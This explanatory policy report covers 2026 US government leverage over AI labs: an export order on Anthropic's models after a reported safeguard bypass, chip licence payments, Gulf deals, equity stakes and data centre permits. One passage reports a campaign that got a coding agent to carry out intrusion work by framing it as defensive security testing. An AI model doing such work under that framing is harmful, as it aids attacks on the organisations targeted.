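The deemed export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sends a prompt and receives a reply without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about how the technology works.

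Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a developer collects a model's replies in bulk and trains a rival on them. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay replies that export law does not treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. The comparison is good, but it would be weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic's warnings suggest that distillation is quite practical.

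Lutnick also relied on Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He applied it to every foreign person, including hospital staff in Britain. Commerce could reasonably argue that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, since spies can open accounts in other countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the risk, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

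Lutnick's other legal basis was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask him whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said is-informed letters need no interagency review, but this answers only part of that question because the lawmakers were asking about a separate requirement in the Act.

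### The case for the order

Officials had good reason to worry about someone bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so anyone who fully defeated them would have those abilities. On 12 June officials could not be sure whether Amazon had found a small gap or part of a much larger one. Withdrawing a model by mistake costs money and inconveniences its users, but the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid can't be undone.

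*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, discovered in September 2025, in which Anthropic's coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The operators got the agent to do this by presenting the work as defensive security testing. This makes Anthropic's statement that the June bypass involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work" less reassuring.

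The administration also thought Anthropic was complacent. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials told Politico that they had turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic publicly warns about dangerous models, so it opened itself to this criticism when it declined a request to pause one, whether or not the bypass was serious.

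Officials reportedly also had concerns about China. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, though the evidence for this is unclear. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later reported a further worry that some Mythos partners were too close to China. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If officials had that concern, it would help explain why they restricted Mythos too. A bypass of Fable's safeguards was a weak reason to withdraw a model that had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to chosen partners.

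Anthropic's strongest reply is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

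An administration official told Axios that other models were less of a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. That explains why the government was watching this model so closely, but it would explain why this bypass was urgent only if the bypass unlocked abilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic's tests suggest that it didn't.

Kessler insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, officials had a good argument for a short pause while experts checked Amazon's report, but a much weaker one for a worldwide ban "until further notice".

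However, officials may not have had a milder way to force a pause. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies, so it uses emergency controls and private pressure.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 US companies and agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The export controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

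Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his 30 June letter as saying a licence is "no longer required". Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Commerce and Anthropic confirmed the decision that night. Fable was available again on 1 July.

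Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic promised because of the order, since it had already been letting the government test its models before release for nearly two years.

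After the order ended, the government still had a say in who received Mythos 5. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to other partners at home and abroad.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable, and has employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which a law on economic sanctions protects.

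A challenge to an export order is harder to win than Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Actions that Commerce takes under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Judge Lin later used to cancel Hegseth's boycott. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left no ban for an injunction to stop. No ruling has been reported in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, so whether using a model is an export remains an open question. Courts sometimes hear a challenge to a measure that the government has dropped but could easily bring back. Kessler's testimony in July would help Legion argue that its case should go ahead, since he said that BIS could still restrict models whose developers skip the voluntary process.

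### Why Anthropic complied

In February Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the consequences. On 12 June it again resisted a government demand, but only until Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Officials had made a request at 1 p.m. that Anthropic could lawfully decline. Once the letter arrived, serving any foreign user might violate export law, and the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

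The Export Control Reform Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach $300,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Commerce never said how it would count violations. If it had counted each foreign user as one violation, 10,000 foreign users would have exposed Anthropic to $3 billion in civil penalties. The company said it had hundreds of millions of users in all.

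Going to court first would probably not have helped. In March, Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon only 17 days after suing. At the same speed, a lawsuit filed on the day of the export order would have brought relief on 29 June, one day before Lutnick withdrew the order. Until then, the company would have had to comply or risk prosecution, while arguing in court with the officials it needed to persuade.

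Anthropic also had an unusually strong commercial reason to settle, because it had confidentially filed to go public weeks before the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the share sale could be hindered by open hostility with the administration or by the risk of officials switching off its models again.

Anthropic could comply without breaking a safety commitment, because the Commerce Department wanted it to keep a model away from people who might misuse it. The Pentagon had wanted permission for uses that Anthropic considered dangerous, so agreeing would have risked the harm its limits were meant to prevent. Two days before the Commerce order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to the evidence and procedure behind the order,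 but not to the principle that the government could block a model.

A government can therefore use the same kind of leverage to make a lab more cautious or less. A lab that can resist any government demand could also keep a dangerous model on the market. But demanding more restriction does not always make people safer. The order cut off defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and the improved safeguards now block some legitimate work.

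### OpenAI's staged release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which implies a stronger government role than OpenAI's wording does. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards a wider release and, according to Axios, said government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

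The executive order had proposed almost this same kind of staged release as a voluntary option. But after 12 June, labs knew what might happen if they declined. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government first. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, concluded that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

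OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release anyway, since labs have their own reasons to be careful with models that are good at hacking. Still, Commerce had made refusal look risky without issuing a public order to OpenAI. Labs also have to guess which models qualify under the arrangement, because the test is classified. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might respond by being less open with the government about their models, which would make the next risk harder to judge.

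### The countries that rely on American models

Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable on the same evening as everyone else. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about relying on other countries' technology.

Even the 26 June exemption favoured American institutions. A French engineer at a listed US company could use Mythos again, but the French government could not. This was awkward for the administration, which had a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, software and models (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

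On 5 June, a US national security memorandum told agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way a week later.

*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That is probably right about the motive, since the order covered every country and Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too. But a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whatever the motive.

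Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can reduce this exposure but not remove it. The cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Smaller countries could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, or keep open-weight models in reserve, since no government can remotely switch off an open-weight model that has already been downloaded.

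A country that switched to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 after losing access to an American model would keep its independence but have a less capable tool for finding flaws in its own systems. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, then a leading Chinese open-weight model, 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in widely used browser software. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, for now, most successful intrusions exploit basic security failures, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

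## Chip export licences and what governments ask for them

The June order on Anthropic's models used export law to stop a product, but with chips the Trump administration has more often used it to bargain. In May 2025 the administration announced a deal in which the United Arab Emirates promised investment and tighter security in return for chips. Since August 2025 it has also asked chipmakers for a share of their sales to China. A lab that installs its chips in the United States needs no export licence, so these bargains affect labs mainly when they build abroad, or through the companies that supply and fund them.

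### How Commerce decides

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control office, naming the chip, the buyer and the intended use. BIS passes the application to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce considers the case, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting time spent waiting for more information or for assurances from a foreign government.

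How much governments and exporters can bargain over chip exports depends on the review policy. There is nothing to negotiate if exports are banned outright or unrestricted. Under case-by-case review, officials can approve, refuse, attach conditions or delay, and an exporter has little chance of getting a court to speed up the decision.

Officials can also speed up licence approvals as a favour. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales of the chip faster.

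*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes three views of what chip export licences are for. Some officials want to keep advanced chips within a small group of allies, and others want to sell them widely before Chinese rivals catch up. A third group wants to trade access for geopolitical and technological concessions, such as safety and security standards. The paper was written before the Trump administration began asking for money in return for licences.

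### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped those sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could not easily use elsewhere. Three months later officials reversed the policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher relates in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But the licences came only in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump. By then Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China under the licences, down from the 20% Trump said he had first asked for.

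Trump and Huang bargained again over the H200, a more powerful chip. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang described the talks to members of Congress on 1 December 2026. By his account, Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25%. Trump had announced the 25% figure himself in December 2025, but the claim that he first demanded 50% relies on Huang's testimony. Huang was under oath, but he answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

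An example with invented numbers shows why a chipmaker would accept such terms. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make.

| Government's share | Government receives | Chipmaker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No licence, no sale | $0 | $0 |
| 15% | $15 | $45 |
| 25% | $25 | $35 |
| 50% | $50 | $10 |

Even at 50% the chipmaker does better than with no sale. If the chip is already in a warehouse, the $40 has been spent, and the company gains from selling at almost any share below 100%. Economists call this hold-up, and the H20 was unusually exposed to it because Nvidia had built it for one market. A chipmaker is in a stronger position when other customers want everything it can make. If the same factory capacity could earn $60 profit from an American buyer, Nvidia would do better to refuse even the 15% deal, unless it valued a foothold in China for later. Huang evidently valued one,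 since he estimated the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year.

The administration's best argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on American technology, while the newest chips remain off limits. That supports granting the licence but doesn't explain the 25% payment. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The payment doesn't reduce the danger if a chip would help China's military, and Commerce has no security reason to withhold the licence if it wouldn't.

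### The legal objections

Article I of the US Constitution forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government had based it on the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a payment for services. A charge set as a percentage of sales has the same defect because it also depends on the value of the goods.

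The government had two possible answers. The first is that the companies agreed to pay, which is unconvincing if they could not get a licence otherwise. The second, more promising answer is that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly from there to China has never left an American state.

The Export Control Reform Act creates a separate problem because it prohibits any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The companies agreed to pay while waiting for licences, so it is hard to deny that the payments are connected with their applications, although officials could argue that a payment due after a sale is not an application fee.

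No court has ruled on either question. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue, but they wanted the sales. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had published no regulation requiring the 15% payment, and that making it could expose the company to litigation.

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% import duty on certain advanced chips, which gave the administration a different way to collect money from chip sales to China. He used a law on imports that threaten national security. The same week, the Commerce Department moved H200 exports to China to case-by-case review and required independent testing in the United States before shipment. H200s bound for China therefore enter the United States from Taiwan, incur the duty, and are then exported.

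An import duty is neither a licence fee nor, on paper, an export tax, but a challenger could argue that this one works as an export tax because it exempts chips for American data centres. The government's answer about Taiwan is also weaker now that the chips leave for China from the United States. Huang's account of haggling over the percentage would help a challenger too. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia would comply with such a demand if the rule came through proper procedures and covered the whole industry.

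### Where the China deals stand

The government has raised much less money than one might expect from the percentages. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

Approvals have since grown faster than deliveries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Nearly 580,000 of those were H200s. The approvals came within six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Yet Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*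 (2026). The first limited deliveries under China's own import licences followed in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Sales therefore depend on Chinese permission to buy as well as on US export licences, for which Washington can charge.

In early December 2026 the 25% arrangement was still in place, but political opinion had turned against it. BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened export controls since mid-November, including on foreign data centres that rent computing power to China. The Republican chairmen who questioned Huang want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. If a law banned the sales outright, the president could no longer bargain over licences for them.

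### What the Gulf states promised

The United Arab Emirates has energy, land and money for data centres but needs American chips. The Biden administration extended licence requirements for the best chips to some Middle Eastern countries and also approved a deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading Emirati technology company. To help win American trust, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, which is the kind of concession Winter-Levy's third group had in mind.

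The Trump administration asked for investment as well. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the UAE that included a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

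The Wall Street Journal reported in early October that Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments before he approved the licences. The first approvals came that month but excluded G42. In November, Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The six months between the announcement and G42's approval gave Lutnick time to turn a general promise into specific projects, but delayed the Emiratis' campus.

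OpenAI has an interest in these licences because of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centres on the campus. Chen notes that the project was announced less than a week after the chip deal. G42 is building the site, which OpenAI and the software company Oracle plan to operate. If Commerce holds back chips, OpenAI loses capacity it has planned for, even though another company applies for the licence.

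The Emirati government also has leverage, because it controls the land, the power supply and physical access to the machines. Supporters of tighter controls told Winter-Levy that a host government with physical access could more easily steal a model's weights, or might even seize a data centre if a breakthrough seemed close. The UAE would probably lose its future supply of chips if it seized one, which is a strong deterrent as long as it needs more. A milder demand, such as access for Emirati agencies on easier terms, would carry less risk, and OpenAI would find it harder to refuse once the data centres were full of chips.

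### Intel's shares

The government has also converted financial support into ownership. Intel, the American chipmaker, had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises domestic chip factories, and under a related military programme. In August 2025 it agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each in return for $8.9 billion. The money came from those grants, as Stan (2026) points out in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Congress had designed the CHIPS Act programme to hand out grants without taking shares.

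Intel's board thought it had little choice, according to shareholder lawsuit documents quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026). A Commerce lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board materials also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that directors should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". These are Intel's own notes of the pressure, and the full minutes remain sealed at the company's request. But Intel's staff prepared the notes for the directors' decision, before any lawsuit gave them a reason to exaggerate.

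The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's directors and Lutnick in March 2026, alleging that the directors had breached their duties (The D&O Diary, 2026). Paisner calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure, and Lutnick had the case moved from a Delaware state court to a federal one (Bloomberg Law, *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. The directors can argue that the government's goodwill was worth the shares, and Trump often points out that Intel's stock has risen since the deal.

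The government's stake in Intel gives it little formal control. The stake carries no board seat, and the Commerce Department said it would vote with Intel's board, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Intel also promised to keep delivering chips to the Pentagon. The public record shows pressure on Intel to hand over the shares, but it has so far shown no case of officials using them to direct the company.

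Intel was an early example of a wider policy of taking government stakes in companies. The government held stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has said he also thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious, but that Trump had not yet raised it with the company.

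### Proposed stakes in frontier labs

In June 2026 Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that by July OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. No report up to early December 2026 says the government has taken a stake in a frontier lab.

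Five per cent of Anthropic would be worth $70 billion at the valuation it was seeking in November, almost eight times what the government paid for its Intel shares. A lab might still think it worthwhile to give the government that stake. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If every lab gave the same share, none would gain an advantage over the others. But if giving were voluntary, a lab that declined could stand out, much as Anthropic did when its rivals signed the Pentagon's terms.

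The government also had less to trade with OpenAI than with Intel, because OpenAI was not awaiting payment of a large federal grant. OpenAI has asked for support, though. According to Chen, it proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres in an October 2025 letter to the White House. A credit that Congress writes into law would give officials less leverage than a grant, since a company that meets the conditions can claim it without asking officials for a favour.

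### Pressure through suppliers, clouds and investors

Washington has used direct leverage on a lab, most clearly in the June order. The evidence for leverage through other companies is thinner.

| Route to the lab | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The government obtained payments from Nvidia and shares from Intel | Officials could press a supplier to delay a lab's chips |
| Cloud provider | Hegseth told military contractors, which include Amazon and Google, to stop dealing with Anthropic | Officials could tie a cloud company's export licences to a lab's conduct |
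| Foreign investor or host | The UAE made promises in return for chips | Washington or Abu Dhabi could use Emirati money or sites to influence a lab |

Nvidia is the most plausible intermediary for government pressure among the chip suppliers. It sells to nearly every lab, has agreed to invest in several of them, and needs licences from the same department that restricted Anthropic's models. Trump also has influence over its leadership. CBS News reported that he pushed for Huang's reinstatement while owning millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and Primack writes that he has shown he can bully the board. But Nvidia would lose sales by withholding chips from a large customer, and Anthropic can also run its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon. Both companies have their own business with the government, so their chips protect Anthropic better from a shortage than from political pressure.

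An AI lab can depend on a cloud company's export licence even if the lab has no data centre abroad. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using chips licensed for the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic there. If the US Commerce Department withdrew the licences, both labs could lose some capacity to serve customers in the region.

AI labs are also connected to the Gulf through investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended seeking Gulf money but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give the funds some soft power over the company. He did not describe any demand that a fund had made.

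Pressure of this kind would be hard to detect. If a lab's chips arrive late, it may not know whether the cause is a production delay, a more profitable customer or a request from the US government, and a supplier waiting for its own export licences has good reason not to tell it. The lab might have a First Amendment claim under *NRA v. Vullo*, but it would first have to prove that the government made the request.

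## Electricity, land and environmental permits for data centres

In the United States, state and local officials make most decisions about where data centres can be built and what can power them. The federal departments that clashed with Anthropic in 2026 therefore have less control over data centres than over contracts or exports. They have been gaining more control, mostly by offering developers help.

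### From farmland to data centre in Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Related Digital, a property developer, is building a data centre there for Oracle and OpenAI. It will draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, enough for more than a million homes.

The developer first needed the 575-acre site rezoned, but the township board voted 4–1 against this in September 2025, according to The Gander (2025), a Michigan news site. The developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of "exclusionary zoning", which in Michigan means shutting out a legitimate land use for which there is a need. The township settled in October. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* explains that the township faced heavy legal costs and might have lost anyway.

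The settlement allows the data centre on conditions that include payments of $8 million for local fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund, according to the environmental news outlet Planet Detroit (2025). The developer must also preserve about 200 acres of the site and, according to The Sun Times News, may not expand the data centre later.

DTE Energy, the local utility, next needed the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve its contracts to supply the site with electricity. These include a power supply agreement of about 19 years and a 15-year energy storage agreement, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The commission approved them on 18 December without a formal hearing, although the public versions were heavily redacted. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the commission to open a contested case, Michigan Public reported.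 That would let outside parties present evidence and question witnesses. Consumer advocates worried that other customers would pay for the new grid equipment if the data centre closed early.

The state's environment department, EGLE, issued an air permit on 13 January 2026 for 14 diesel backup generators and a fire pump (Planet Detroit, 2026). The permit could be limited to this equipment because DTE will supply the site's everyday power. A developer that can't get enough power from the grid has to burn fuel on site around the clock, which requires a much more demanding permit.

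| Approval | Who decides | Timing at Saline | Main route for a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Township board | Refused in September 2025, settled in October | County court |
| Power contracts | State utility commission | Approved seven weeks after the project's announcement | Rehearing, then the state appeals court |
| Air permit for generators | State environment department | Issued three months after the settlement | County court |
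| Wetlands and river work | State environment department | Public hearing, then a further request in July 2026 | Administrative hearing, then court |
| Federal environmental review | The federal agency involved | Needed only if a project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit | Federal court |

Michigan also decided on the wetlands permit, because it is one of the few states that run the wetlands permit programme themselves. In most of the country, the Army Corps of Engineers issues these permits under federal law.

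Residents had fewer ways to stop the project than the developer had to revive it. One resident asked the county court to block it, alleging that officials had broken the state's Open Meetings Act when they approved the settlement (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan Regulators Approve State's First Hyperscale Data Center*, 2025). Construction went ahead. By late July 2026 the developer was seeking another permit involving the Saline River (Braddock, *Saline River at center of permit request*, 2026). Cars 108, a local radio station, gave 2027 as the expected completion date.

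### Stopped work and moratoria

Google's experience in the same state shows that a project can still be held up after it has its main approvals. On 14 October 2026 the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for a one-gigawatt Google data centre. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) called this the last major permitting hurdle. By the end of November, Wayne County had halted work at the site, according to *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout* (Blitchok, 2026). Law360's *Mich. AG Challenges Google Data Center Power Deal Approval* reported that Nessel had meanwhile asked the utility commission to reconsider Google's power deal and either protect other customers better or reject it.

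Some local governments have paused new data centre projects. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project whose developer would not name its eventual user. Several Michigan communities did the same while they wrote rules on noise and how far buildings must be from roads. Statewide moratoriums may soon follow. Blitchok reported that advocacy groups expect Michigan's next governor, Jocelyn Benson, to impose one.

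Temporary moratoria are difficult to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But a moratorium is a poor way to punish a particular lab, because it stops the lab's rivals too. A moratorium with exemptions is more worrying, because whoever grants them could refuse one to a particular lab.

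### What the federal government has offered

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 on data centre permitting aimed to speed up environmental reviews and also directed the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for "qualifying projects". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* also lists loan guarantees and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy a project's output, among the forms of support.

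A data centre can qualify for federal support through its size. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the thresholds as $500 million of investment and 100 megawatts of demand. Some cabinet members, including the Secretary of Defense, can also select projects themselves, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Pete Hegseth, who holds that post and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, can therefore help decide which data centres receive federal support.

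Federal land and loans add to the government's leverage over AI labs. If a developer accepts a federal loan, for example, officials could later withdraw it. A lab can avoid most of this leverage by building on private land with private money, since such a project often needs little from the federal government.

Building on federal land makes a lab more dependent on the government. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then invited proposals from developers. The sites appeal to labs partly because they have existing power infrastructure and don't need county zoning approval. But the department is the landlord as well as a regulator, and it would set the terms of the lease. If a lab later fell out with the administration, the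 department could be slow to approve an extension or a new power line.

Federal regulators have also tried to shorten the wait for a grid connection, which can last years. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules for connecting large electricity users to the interstate transmission system. The law let Wright propose a rule, but FERC decided whether to adopt it. In December FERC told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write transparent rules for data centres built beside power plants. In January 2026 it approved a fast track for large users in the central United States. Its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) describes both decisions.

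FERC acted more broadly on 18 June 2026, issuing separate orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates. According to the law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), the orders give guidance and leave each operator to defend its present rules or propose better ones, rather than imposing a single national set of terms. Hissom, a utility accountant, reported that the orders concern users of 20 megawatts or more and will make them pay more of the cost of upgrading the grid.

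The FERC orders move some authority to the federal government but probably give the administration little new leverage over an individual lab. A published tariff applies to every customer that meets its terms, so a grid operator that put one lab at the back of the queue would have to explain why. States also keep their authority over retail electricity sales, which is why Michigan's commission ruled on the Saline contracts.

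### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI avoided the wait for the grid by bringing its own power plant. In 2024 it began running gas turbines at Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, without an air permit. Opponents later counted as many as 35. The county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first had started. Community groups appealed, but *Primary documents*, an unsigned online chronology, records that the county's air pollution board dismissed their appeal as moot in December, by six votes to one.

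By then xAI had repeated the approach in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year. xAI had 27 turbines in place by April 2026 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*) and 57 by June (Mississippi Today, 2026, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*).

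xAI applied to build a permanent plant with 41 turbines. Hundreds of people gathered to oppose it in February 2026, but state regulators unanimously approved the permit three weeks later (Mississippi Free Press, *xAI gas turbines causing harm in Southaven, NAACP argues*). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and local groups appealed against the permit on 9 April (NAACP, 2026). On 14 April, the NAACP also sued xAI in federal court over the turbines already running.

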